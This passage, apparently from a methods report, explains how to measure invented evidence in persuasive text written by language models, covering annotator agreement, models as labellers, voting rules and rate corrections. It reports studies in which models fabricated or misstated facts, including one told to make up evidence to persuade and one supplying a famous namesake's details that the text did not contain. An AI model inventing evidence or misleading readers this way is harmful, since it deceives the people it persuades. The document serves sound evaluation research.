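Both kappas also measure agreement on an easier task than recognising a false authority. One example in *BAIT*'s codebook is Helena Marsh, a "leading nutrition expert" who warns that a change to a product could be devastating for children but cites no evidence. Annotators can agree about this example without asking whether Marsh exists. They also found it harder to locate the trigger than to decide whether an article contained it. To measure agreement on passages, *BAIT* applies the formula for agreement on yes cases to the words each annotator marked, and the result for authority bias was 0.46.

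### False statements and misleading statements

Of the 14 tags that Jones and colleagues used, "misleading statements" had the lowest agreement, with a kappa of 0.36 and an alpha of 0.44. According to the appendix, kappa measures agreement between the two researchers, while alpha also includes GPT-5.5, the language model that later tagged the whole collection. The main text gives the two figures "for both human and LLM judges", which could be misread as one figure for people and the other for models.

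| Tag | Kappa, two researchers | Alpha, two researchers and GPT-5.5 | Share of language models' conversations tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.76 | 0.76 | 51% |
| Appeal to authority | 0.56 | 0.70 | 7% |
| Misleading statements | 0.36 | 0.44 | 37% |

With three judges, alpha is roughly an average over the three pairs. An alpha above the researchers' kappa therefore suggests that the model agreed with them more than they agreed with each other. For misleading statements, the model's average agreement with the two researchers would have been about 0.48. This figure is probably slightly too high, because Jones and colleagues chose the model's settings and prompt by comparing its tags with these same human labels.

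The paradox can't explain the low kappa for misleading statements, because the tag isn't rare. If the researchers used the two tags about as often as they appear in the whole collection, they disagreed about misleading statements in around 42 of the 140 conversations, and about false ones in around 17. Jones and colleagues say they interpret the misleading tag cautiously and suggest that such statements may be especially hard to identify. To tag a misleading omission, for example, an annotator has to know what the persuader left out and decide whether it mattered.

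The higher agreement on false statements may not carry over to invented evidence, because the false-statement tag also applies when a persuader only repeats its assigned answer and that answer is false. Annotators could have agreed almost all the time by saying yes whenever the model argued for the wrong answer, without checking any of the facts it offered. A tag limited to made-up facts would probably have had lower agreement.

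How the tags were selected also affects these figures. The researchers began with 50 possible strategies, dropped three that neither of them ever marked, kept those with adequate agreement and combined related ones. They then measured agreement for the final tags on the same 140 conversations. Tags that scored well partly by luck were more likely to be kept, so agreement may be lower on new conversations. *BAIT* also removed triggers that annotators couldn't reliably tell apart, but did so in practice rounds before the annotators labelled the 50 articles. All 140 conversations came from one experiment, so nobody has measured agreement on the conversations in which people or the newer GPT-5 did the persuading.

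### What to publish

Researchers should publish the four counts for every label so that readers can calculate any of the measures above, including ones the researchers consider misguided. The counts for each label fit on one line, as the table below shows for three of the labels discussed above. The counts for authority are reconstructed from the published figures.

| | Bandwagon effect (*BAIT*) | Authority (Jones and colleagues) | Request for explanation (Unterbusch and colleagues) |
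|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes / one yes / both no | 1 / 5 / 44 | 5 / 7 / 128 | 13 / 24 / 448 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on yes cases | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Agreement on no cases | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Kappa, with 95% interval | 0.23 (−0.22 to 0.69) | 0.56 (0.27 to 0.85) | 0.50 (0.32 to 0.67) |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The full table should also show how many of the "one yes" items each annotator marked yes, because a split of 13 to 0, as with *BAIT*'s negativity label, needs a different remedy from a split of 7 to 6.

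The intervals in the table come from the standard large-sample formula, which is only a rough guide when both annotators marked yes on just one text. A common alternative is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled texts, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa each time. For the bandwagon label, the one article that both annotators marked yes would be missing from 36% of these samples. If the units are citations or claims, the program should draw whole texts, because items from the same text tend to be similar.

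*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* comes close to this standard. It gives raw agreement, kappa with an interval and AC1 for each pair of annotators, states how common the label was, and includes the full tables in an appendix. One pair had a kappa of 0.47 on 40 articles, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.73. The interval shows that 40 articles were too few to tell whether the pair agreed poorly or fairly well.

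*RupeeBias* reports agreement only as PABAK. Its score of 0.99 means that the two validators hardly ever disagreed, but readers can't tell from it whether any sentences were faulty or whether both validators flagged any of the same ones.

AC1 should only be reported alongside other measures of agreement, and readers shouldn't judge it by the scale for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable, which undermines Unterbusch and colleagues' description of their AC1 as nearly perfect.

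Researchers should choose their main measure before they see the results, as Menzner and Leidner recommend, because the choice can change which pair of annotators scores higher. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports scores for pairs of clinicians who diagnosed schizoid personality disorder. One pair scored lower than another on kappa (0.600 versus 0.737) but higher on AC1 (0.840 versus 0.820).

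For rare inventions, the sample needs enough yes cases, however many texts that takes. Either researcher tagged 12 conversations for authority, and both tagged five of those (42%, with an interval from about 19% to 68%). With 100 such conversations and the same share, the interval would have run from 33% to 52%. Finding 100 at the rate these 12 turned up would take nearly 1,200 conversations. Researchers can read fewer texts if they add some that are likely to contain inventions, but they should then report agreement on the added texts separately, because kappa and raw agreement both depend on how common the label is in the sample.

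### When annotators share a wrong rule

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. Suppose that five of 20 citations are invented, and that four of those five name real researchers in the field as their authors. Two annotators have both learned to accept a citation if its first author has published in the field. Both mark only the invented citation whose author doesn't exist, so they agree on all 20 labels but miss four invented citations.

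Suppose the labelers all miss the same four of five invented citations in a set of 20 and label the other 16 correctly. They agree on every citation, so raw agreement, kappa, alpha, PABAK and AC1 are all 1.00, but the study would report that 5% of the citations are invented when the true rate is 25%.

A third annotator searches for titles instead and marks all five correctly. She agrees with each of her colleagues on 16 of the 20 citations, with a kappa of 0.27. Researchers who judged their annotators by agreement alone would conclude that she needed more training.

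Annotators are particularly likely to share a wrong rule if the same person trained them, if the codebook contains the mistake, or if they all use the same incomplete database. A more detailed codebook will raise agreement even if the added details are wrong.

In *BAIT*, the two annotators agreed on at least one label that the final version reversed. Between them they marked six articles for the bandwagon effect, but seven articles have that label in the final version, so at least one of the seven was among the 44 that both had marked no. The benchmark's first author, who reviewed every label, presumably saw something that both had missed, though the mistake could have been hers.

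For this reason, agreement between people is a poor upper limit on how well anyone can do the task. *BAIT* treats its annotators' agreement as a practical upper limit for the models it tests, but Menzner and Leidner deny that agreement limits an automatic classifier in this way, and James relays a similar warning. In the example of the 20 citations, the third annotator's agreement with her two colleagues is low because she is more accurate than both of them.

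Disagreement is more informative about accuracy. If a citation is either invented or genuine, two annotators who label it differently can't both be right, so together they made at least as many errors as they had disagreements. On the app reviews, the pairs made at least 24 errors in 970 labels. Disagreements don't give an upper limit on errors, because the table records an item that both annotators mislabeled as an agreement. To find those errors, researchers need ground truth, for example from invented citations that they planted themselves.

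## Language models as annotators

A study of persuasive text may need thousands of searches, and few projects can pay people to do them all. Researchers often give the codebook to a language model instead and have people check a sample of its labels.

### How a model labels sentences

In experiments by Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a language model tried to talk American adults out of conspiracy theories about two shootings: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The researchers wanted to know which persuasive strategies the model had used, so they had another model, GPT-4o, label its sentences:

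1. They split the model's side of each conversation into sentences.
2. They gave GPT-4o one target sentence at a time, with the two sentences before it for context and a codebook that defined seven strategies and gave examples of each.
3. They made a new request for every sentence, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They also set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary at random, to zero.
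4. They recruited 176 people to label 300 randomly chosen sentences with nearly identical instructions. Between nine and eleven people labelled each sentence, and the majority's answer became the standard for judging GPT-4o.

GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 91.75% of the yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.62. Both answered no on 83% of the decisions. The published percentages can be converted into counts for each strategy, and the counts for four strategies are below.

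| Strategy | Both yes | Only GPT-4o | Only the majority | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, evidence and reasoning | 65 | 18 | 35 | 182 | 82% | 0.58 |
| Credible sources | 30 | 6 | 22 | 242 | 91% | 0.63 |
| Emphasising unknowns | 33 | 33 | 4 | 230 | 88% | 0.57 |
| Stories, metaphors or examples | 1 | 4 | 2 | 293 | 98% | 0.24 |

The first three kappas are close, but GPT-4o's errors go in opposite directions. It missed 22 of the 52 sentences that the majority marked for credible sources, so its labels would put this strategy in 12% of sentences instead of 17%. They would put an emphasis on unknowns in 22% instead of 12%. The lowest kappa depends on a single sentence that both GPT-4o and the majority marked.

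These figures may be slightly too favourable. GPT-4o's labels appear in the table of results as the "sixth round", which suggests the researchers had revised its instructions several times. If they compared each version with the same 300 sentences, agreement on new sentences would probably be lower.

The first two strategies don't measure invented evidence. "Credible sources" covers advice such as checking a claim against trusted outlets, and "facts, evidence and reasoning" covers any factual argument, whether or not the facts are right. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the persuading model wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered, and the codebook had no label for this.

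### Models with and without search

GPT-4o was given only the text, which is enough for recognising a strategy. For invented evidence, a model given only the text can split it, mark the items offered as evidence and identify which are detailed enough to search for. It can also flag that item D credits a physicist with a view on schools, but it can't establish that the journal in item B doesn't exist.

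A language model that hasn't searched for a source can't correctly label it "unverifiable". When the annotator is a model that doesn't search, the codebook needs to include a label like "not searched" on every item that depends on a lookup.

A model with search, such as the ones in CiteTracer, can look for the source. It should return the same kind of search record as a human annotator, because without one nobody can tell whether its label came from a page it found or from its training data.

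### How *When the Text Is Silent* tested for memory

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested whether models fill gaps in a text from memory. They wrote short texts about ordinary people with the same names as 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia. They then asked a model to label the occupation, country, age bracket and gender of the person in each text. They told it to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine".

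The texts came in four versions. Two contradicted the facts about the famous person, either outright ("a 58-year-old plumber") or through clues such as a year of birth. A third agreed with the facts, and the fourth gave no relevant information. One text of the fourth kind, about a namesake of the singer Sheryl Crow, mentioned only long walks and a vegetable garden, so "cannot determine" was the correct label for every field.

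Each text also appeared with up to four other names in place of the famous one. One shared the first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated synthetic name. Only the name changed, so any difference in the labels had to come from it.

Wang and Song tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. When asked directly, the models recognised between 93% and 99% of the famous people, so all three had the knowledge that could lead them astray. None of them used it when the text contradicted it. When the text gave no information, Claude and Gemini still answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country, but GPT-5.6 Luna often supplied the famous person's details:

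| Field | Famous name minus synthetic name, standard instructions | With a threat of removal for low accuracy | With a bonus for specific answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 points | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 points | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 points | 16.6 | 14.6 |

It labelled Crow's namesake an entertainer, for example. Names that shared only a first name or surname with the famous person never had this effect, and names one edit away had it about 1% of the time. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points when the famous person had attracted steady public attention and 7.3 points when that attention lasted a single month.

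Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave without support from the text, 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person. The usual check, comparing labels with a source such as an encyclopaedia, would have counted those 354 as correct and missed the lack of support.

Warning the model that the person might share a name with a public figure reduced the effect to zero, as did replacing the name with a placeholder. On texts that did indicate gender, the warning lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, while the placeholder raised it to 100%.

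There is good evidence that the effect is real for this model. Wang and Song set aside 695 of the 995 people until they had fixed their predictions, and the occupation effect among those 695 was 16.3 points. But the other two models didn't show the effect, each model answered each prompt only once, and the texts were only a sentence or two long. The experiment also concerned facts about people, so any conclusion about citations is an inference.

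### Judging sources from memory

Whether a source supports a claim is the label most similar to those in Wang and Song's experiment, because it also depends on what a particular document contains. Suppose a text cites a paywalled article for a fall in resignations, and a model checks the claim against the article's free abstract. If the abstract reports a rise, the experiment suggests that the model will follow the abstract. If the abstract gives no figure, the model may mark the claim as supported because other research in its training data found a fall. The second case is more worrying because misrepresented sources often don't mention the claim at all.

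Whether a cited source exists is a fact about the world, so a model that remembers the source correctly can label it correctly. A model that encountered Thompson's *Is four less than five?* in training, for example, may rightly label it real without a search. But memory is unreliable for obscure sources. A district report may appear in the training data only once or not at all, and a model that has never encountered it has no basis for labeling it invented.

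Models can also report knowledge of things that don't exist. When Wang and Song asked models whether they knew of a real person with each synthetic name, Claude answered yes for 5% of the names, GPT-5.6 Luna for 15% and Gemini for 20%, although the prompt told them not to guess. These figures are upper limits on false recognition, because the researchers screened out only well-documented people. Some of the names may belong to other real people, so some of the yes answers may be correct. An invented citation contains more that a model could recognise than a name does, since its title usually sounds right for the field and its authors may be real.

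The rule given earlier for failed searches can also be applied to a model's memory. Suppose a model marks 30% of real local reports as recognised, and 15% of invented ones. If 20% of the cited reports are invented, the probability that a report is invented rises only to 23% when the model doesn't recognise it and falls only to 11% when it does, so neither result is enough to label the report as real or invented.

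The codebook should therefore tell the model to judge whether a source exists only from pages it has retrieved, and whether the source supports the claim only from the passage it is given. It shouldn't threaten or reward the model in ways that discourage it from answering "unverifiable". Replacing the title and authors with a placeholder won't help the model judge whether a source exists, because it needs them to look the source up. When the model judges support, researchers could hide these details and show only the claim and the passage, although nobody seems to have tested this for citations.

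The model that wrote a text is a particularly poor choice for judging its sources from memory. In the Old Bailey experiment, models accepted some of their own fabricated claims as true.

### Using disagreement to choose cases for review

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared models with careful human readers on yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy. The three researchers labelled 100 texts from each study, and 13 language models labelled the same texts with the same codebooks.

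The models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

The models tended to disagree with one another on the same texts as the researchers did. To see whether experts could resolve these disagreements, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists who specialised in the topics of two of the studies. For each study, the experts labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

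| Share of identical labels | Texts on which the models agreed most | Texts on which the models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 93% | 60% |
| Between models | 99% | 57% |
| Between experts and models | 90% | 56% |

The fall in agreement from 93% to 60% is large, because two people answering yes or no by coin toss would agree half the time. But the test was small and used only extreme cases. At 93%, the experts split on two of 20 texts, while 60% means splits on eight to eleven of 20.

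Researchers can use this pattern to decide where human review is most needed. Nakamura and colleagues recommend first coding a small random sample by hand to find the codebook's main weaknesses, then running several models on more texts and reviewing the texts on which the models disagree. They also recommend dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, because its disagreements may show only that it can't follow the instructions.

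Some disagreements disappear when the codebook improves. In one of the 14 tasks, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised agreement among the researchers from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, but two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

When models disagree about whether evidence is invented, a person can resolve the disagreement as they would one between human annotators. They can clarify a rule that the models interpreted differently, or open a page that only one model found.

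Agreement between models doesn't show that the remaining labels are right. Even on the texts where the models agreed most, an expert's label differed from a model's in about one in ten comparisons. Some of these differences reflect disagreement among the experts, but they could not be detected from the models' nearly unanimous labels.

The problem could be worse when models judge whether cited evidence exists. Neither the researchers nor the models used outside information in this study, so it shows that models can read a text much as people do, but it didn't test how well they search. Several models that use the same search index will share its gaps and false entries. People should therefore check the items on which the models disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

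### What happens when the evaluator changes

A study's conclusions may also depend on which model does the labelling. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 language models. Three of the tests use another language model as a judge. The researchers used GPT-4o, then repeated the judging with Claude Haiku 4.5.

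The last column below shows the rank correlation between the two resulting rankings of the models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The codeword test comparison covers only 14 models because Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game.

| What the judge decides | Kappa between the two judges | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two written justifications is more persuasive | 0.64 | 0.97 |
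| Whether a listener noticed being tricked into saying a codeword | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| How effective an attempt at persuasion was, from 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The judges agreed most on the third task, yet changing the judge altered the ranking of models on that task the most. Agreement on individual items therefore doesn't predict whether a comparison between models will hold with a different judge. A judge can make many errors without changing the order of models whose scores are far apart, but a few errors may reorder models whose scores are close.

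Judges can rank models in the same order and still report unreliable rates. If one judge finds invented evidence in twice as many texts as another for every model, their rankings will match but their rates will be very different. Only a comparison with trusted labels can show which judge is more accurate. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared two judges with 211 human verdicts on the written justifications. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts at a kappa of 0.62, and the older GPT-4 Turbo at 0.46.

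Changing the whole test affected the model rankings much more than changing the judge. Seven models each came first on at least one of the nine tests, and the average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25. The correlation was low partly because some models refused some tasks, and a refusal scored zero. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average to 0.34.

One of the tests asked models to write misleading evidence for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Refusals can also distort a study of invented evidence, because a model that declines to write a persuasive text can't invent a source in it. The annotating model needs a label for refusals so researchers don't count them as honest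 persuasion.

### Unanimous and majority votes

Researchers who use several models have to combine their answers. They can count a feature as present if any model marks it, if most do, or only if all do. For a rare feature, this choice can make the reported rate several times higher or lower.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 cited sources are invented. Three models each catch 80% of the invented sources and wrongly flag 3% of the genuine ones, which is roughly CiteTracer's false alarm rate. The table shows two cases. In the first, the models make their errors independently. In the second, each model makes the same number of errors as before, but all three miss the same 30 invented sources and wrongly flag the same 98 genuine ones, perhaps because they search the same index. Their other errors are independent.

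| Rule | Independent errors: invented sources found | Independent errors: false alarms | Shared errors: invented sources found | Shared errors: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 160 | 294 | 160 | 294 |
| Any of three | 198 | 856 | 170 | 674 |
| Majority | 179 | 26 | 168 | 110 |
| Unanimous | 102 | 0 | 142 | 98 |

When a single model checks the sources, most of those it flags as invented are genuine. If models' errors are independent, a majority vote among several models removes most false alarms and finds more invented sources than one model does. A unanimous vote removes almost all false alarms but misses nearly half of the invented sources, so the measured rate would be 1% when the true rate is 2%.

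If the models share errors, requiring a unanimous vote loses its main advantage, which is avoiding false alarms. About 59% of the sources flagged unanimously are invented, compared with 60% of those flagged by a majority, and the unanimous vote finds fewer invented sources. Adding more models that search the same index wouldn't remove the 98 shared false alarms. Under a unanimous rule, each extra model can only lower the number of invented sources found, so a single weak model can cause many to be missed.

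Wang and Song's results include both kinds of error. Only GPT-5.6 Luna supplied occupations from memory, so a majority vote of the three models would have removed every one of those labels. But all three sometimes guessed a person's gender from the name when the text didn't indicate it, and a vote can't remove the guesses they share.

Repeated answers from one model are even more likely to share errors than answers from different models. At a temperature of zero, they are nearly identical, so a vote among them adds almost nothing. At higher temperatures, they can show which items the model is unsure about, although Nakamura and colleagues found that how much they show varies by model.

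The best voting rule depends on what happens to the flagged items. A unanimous vote makes sense if a false accusation would do serious harm and nobody will review the labels. Salvi and colleagues required a unanimous vote in the bookselling study, which probably undercounted embellishment. A majority vote is a better default for counting. If people will review every flagged item, the "any" rule is best, because reviewers can remove the false alarms. If the models' errors are independent, reviewers would check 1,054 sources instead of 10,000 and find 198 of the 200 invented ones.

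If the models share errors, the 30 invented sources that all three miss would remain among 9,156 unflagged sources. A random sample of 300 unflagged sources would contain about one of them. Researchers can estimate the number of missed inventions with less work by planting invented sources of their own and counting how many all three models miss. This works only if the planted sources resemble the ones that language models write.

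## From labels to a rate of invented evidence

Once the items have labels, researchers count those marked "invented" and divide by a total. The rate depends on which total they use, how they treat undecided items and how many labels are wrong.

### Rates per claim and rates per text

Suppose each claim a model makes has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others. A text with *n* claims then has a 0.95ⁿ chance of containing no invented claims and a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of containing at least one.

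| Claims in the text | Chance of at least one invented claim | Average number of invented claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.1 |

If two models invent evidence at the same rate per claim, but one makes 22 claims per text and the other makes five, a study that reported only the share of texts with an invention would make the first look three times as bad. The rate per claim measures how often a model invents evidence when it makes a claim, while the rate per text measures how often a reader will encounter an invention. Researchers should publish both, along with the average number of claims per text.

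You can't calculate the share of texts that contain an invention from the share of claims that are invented, because inventions tend to cluster, as they did in the NeurIPS papers. Suppose a model writes 20 texts of 22 claims each and invents 5% of the claims. If all the inventions were in one text, only 5% of the texts would contain one, but if they were spread evenly, every text could.

### How Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims

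The study of political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025 shows how much the choice matters. In three experiments, adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. The researchers then checked the models' claims:

1. GPT-4o read 668,823 messages and listed the claims that someone could check. Its instructions were to keep any place, date or source that the message gave, to word each claim so that it made sense on its own, and to skip anything very obvious.
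2. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short explanation and links.
3. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.
4. Two professional fact-checkers counted and scored the claims in 198 of the messages, so that the researchers could compare their results with GPT-4o's.

The average score was 77, and 19% of the claims scored 50 or lower. Leaving out obvious statements probably raised that share, since obvious statements are usually true.

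GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average of the two fact-checkers' scores, while the fact-checkers' scores had a correlation of only 0.67 with each other. GPT-4o did well by this standard, but a correlation can't confirm the 19%. If GPT-4o had scored every claim 15 points too low, the correlation would have been the same, and many more claims would have counted as inaccurate. The 198 messages also came from a single model, and the researchers chose them to cover the whole range of accuracy evenly. Selecting them this way tends to raise a correlation, because very accurate and very inaccurate messages are easy to tell apart.

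To see what a model built for maximum persuasion would do, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. The last row below is approximate because it is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Most persuasive conditions | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims per conversation | 22.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
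| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 6.8 | 0.9 | 7.5 |

An earlier version of the paper gave 22.1 claims for the most persuasive conditions, with 29.7% of them inaccurate. In both versions, the share of inaccurate claims roughly doubled, and the number of inaccurate claims each person read rose more than sevenfold.

The rate also depends on how it is averaged. To compare models, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation and then averaged the shares, leaving out conversations with no claims. This gives a conversation with two claims as much weight as one with 20. If one of the two claims and two of the 20 are inaccurate, the average share of inaccurate claims is 30%, but only three of the 22 claims, or 14%, are inaccurate.

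### Why these are not rates of invention

In 1,840 of the study's conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, to make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. The share of accurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points lower than when the same model was told to argue from facts and evidence. Persuasion was 0.7 points lower on a 100-point scale of agreement, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the instruction to make up evidence had no clear effect on persuasion.

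The small drop in accuracy has several possible explanations. The model may have seldom followed the instruction, or it may have invented nearly as much without the instruction. It may also have invented many claims that GPT-4o scored as accurate, in which case accuracy scores are a poor way to detect invention. Nobody traced the claims to their sources, so the experiment doesn't show which of these happened.

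As in the earlier rainy-morning survey example, a claim can be inaccurate even if its source is real, and an invented figure can happen to be right. The scoring also had no option for "unverifiable", so a claim with no evidence for or against it still received a number, and a neutral score of 50 counted as inaccurate.

As the table shows, we can infer little from the share of inaccurate claims about how often evidence is invented. In every row, 30% of all claims are inaccurate. The values in the first two columns are assumptions.

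| Inaccurate among invented claims | Inaccurate among other claims | Share of all claims that are invented |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 25% | 8% |

To choose between these rows, researchers would have to trace a sample of claims and find out how often the invented ones were wrong.

### The range left by undecided items

Tracing leaves some items undecided. Suppose that annotators check 200 citations, find that 20 are invented, confirm 150 and can't settle 30.

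| Treatment of the 30 undecided citations | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count none as invented | 20 ÷ 200 | 10% |
| Leave them out | 20 ÷ 170 | 11.8% |
| Count all as invented | 50 ÷ 200 | 25% |

If the other labels are right, the true rate for these citations is between 10% and 25%. The 11.8% figure assumes that invented sources are as common among the undecided citations as among the rest. They are probably more common, because it is easier to confirm that a real source exists than to show that an invented one doesn't. The published result should give both ends of the range, whatever rule a codebook has for individual undecided cases.

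Leaving out undecided items can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model also has 200 citations, with 24 invented, 170 confirmed and six undecided. Without the undecided citations, its rate is 12.4%, slightly worse than the first model's 11.8%. But its range is 12% to 15%, while the first model's goes up to 25%. The first model may invent fewer citations, or it may only appear to because its sources are harder to check.

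Sampling error widens the range further. If the 200 citations are a random sample of everything the model writes, the 95% interval is about 7% to 15% for the lower figure of 10%, and about 20% to 31% for the upper figure of 25%. A cautious summary would therefore be 7% to 31%. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but not the gap between 10% and 25%. To narrow that gap, researchers need to settle some undecided cases, for instance by writing to the organisations that supposedly issued the reports.

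### Correcting a rate for wrong labels

So far the calculations have assumed that the decided labels are right. Researchers can correct a rate for wrong labels if they know their annotators' sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of invented items that the annotators mark as invented, and specificity is the share of genuine items that they leave unmarked.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The items that annotators mark are the invented ones they catch plus the genuine ones they wrongly flag:

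labelled rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true rate = (labelled rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If annotators mark 10% of citations as invented, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. Of 1,000 citations, about 67 are invented, and the annotators catch 53 of them. They also wrongly mark 47 of the 933 genuine ones, for a total of 100. The correction estimates the overall rate but doesn't show which 47 of the 100 marked citations are genuine.

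The formula gives an impossible negative rate whenever the labelled rate is below the false alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests. With the same annotators, a labelled rate of 3% would give −2.7%. False alarms alone could then account for all the marks, so researchers should report a rate near zero with an upper limit.

The formula also becomes unstable when annotators do little better than guessing, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. Sensitivity and specificity then add up to barely more than 1, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. With a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.80, an increase in the labelled rate from 21% to 22% raises the estimated true rate from 10% to 20%.

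A labelled rate of zero is hard to interpret without knowing what share of inventions the annotators catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tests language models as judges that look for faults in the work of automated transaction agents, and in one test the judge reported no faults. The paper argues that such a zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked independently. If annotators who are known to catch 80% of inventions flag none of 200 citations, the true rate is probably below 2%.

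Sensitivity and the labelled rate must also refer to the same unit. Annotators who catch each invented claim half the time, independently, will flag a text with four inventions 94% of the time. If researchers used 0.94 to correct a rate per claim, they would report only about half of the inventions. *Catching One in Five* combines a sensitivity for patterns of faults with a rate per turn of conversation in its own example, so it offers its corrected figures only as a rough illustration.

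### Planted items with known answers

To measure annotators' sensitivity and specificity, researchers can add genuine citations and ones they made up to texts like those in the study, then give the texts to the annotators without saying which citations are which. If the annotators flag 80 of 100 invented citations and five of 100 genuine ones, sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95.

These figures are themselves estimates. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), a paper on the share of people with antibodies to the coronavirus, splits the uncertainty of a corrected rate into three parts, from the main sample, the sensitivity test and the specificity test. The table does the same for the corrected rate of 6.7%, treating all citations as independent.

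| Citations in the main sample | Planted invented | Planted genuine | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.8% to 12.6% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.2% to 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.8% to 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 3.2% to 10.2% |

Labelling five times as many citations, or planting five times as many invented ones, barely narrows the interval. Planting more genuine citations narrows it considerably, because when inventions are rare, nearly all the citations are genuine and a small error in the false alarm rate affects all of them. Planting only invented citations measures the detection rate but not the false alarm rate, which matters more in this case.

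The standard formula for such an interval treats every citation as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) avoids this assumption for its main sample by using a bootstrap. The study used a classifier to decide whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and the classifier correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study resampled whole papers, drew new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty from testing it on only 70 and 94 pairs, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula.

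Planted items can also help with undecided cases. Suppose annotators label 60% of planted inventions "invented" and leave most of the rest undecided, and wrongly label 1% of genuine sources "invented". If they label 10% of the citations being studied "invented", the corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), or about 15%. For the 200 citations above, this would replace the range from 10% to 25% with a single estimate, which has its own margin of error.

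The correction depends on the planted items being as hard to judge as those in the texts being measured. A researcher's inventions may be easier to spot than a language model's, which often carry the names of real specialists. The planted genuine items can also be unrepresentative. If they are all journal articles, annotators will find nearly all of them, and specificity might be estimated at 0.99. If the texts mostly cite local reports, for which specificity is actually 0.95, the formula will turn a labelled rate of 10% into 11.4% instead of 6.7%.

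The same problem arises when researchers use one set of planted items to compare several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this assumes the judge has the same error rates on every model's output. Suppose two models each invent 20% of their sources, but the newer one's inventions are more convincing, so annotators catch 50% of them instead of 80%. With a specificity of 0.95, the labelled rates are 20% and 14%. Correcting both with a sensitivity of 0.80 gives 20% and 12%, so the newer model appears to have improved. Researchers should therefore plant inventions in the style of each model, for example by collecting references that the model made up and that a thorough search has shown not to exist.

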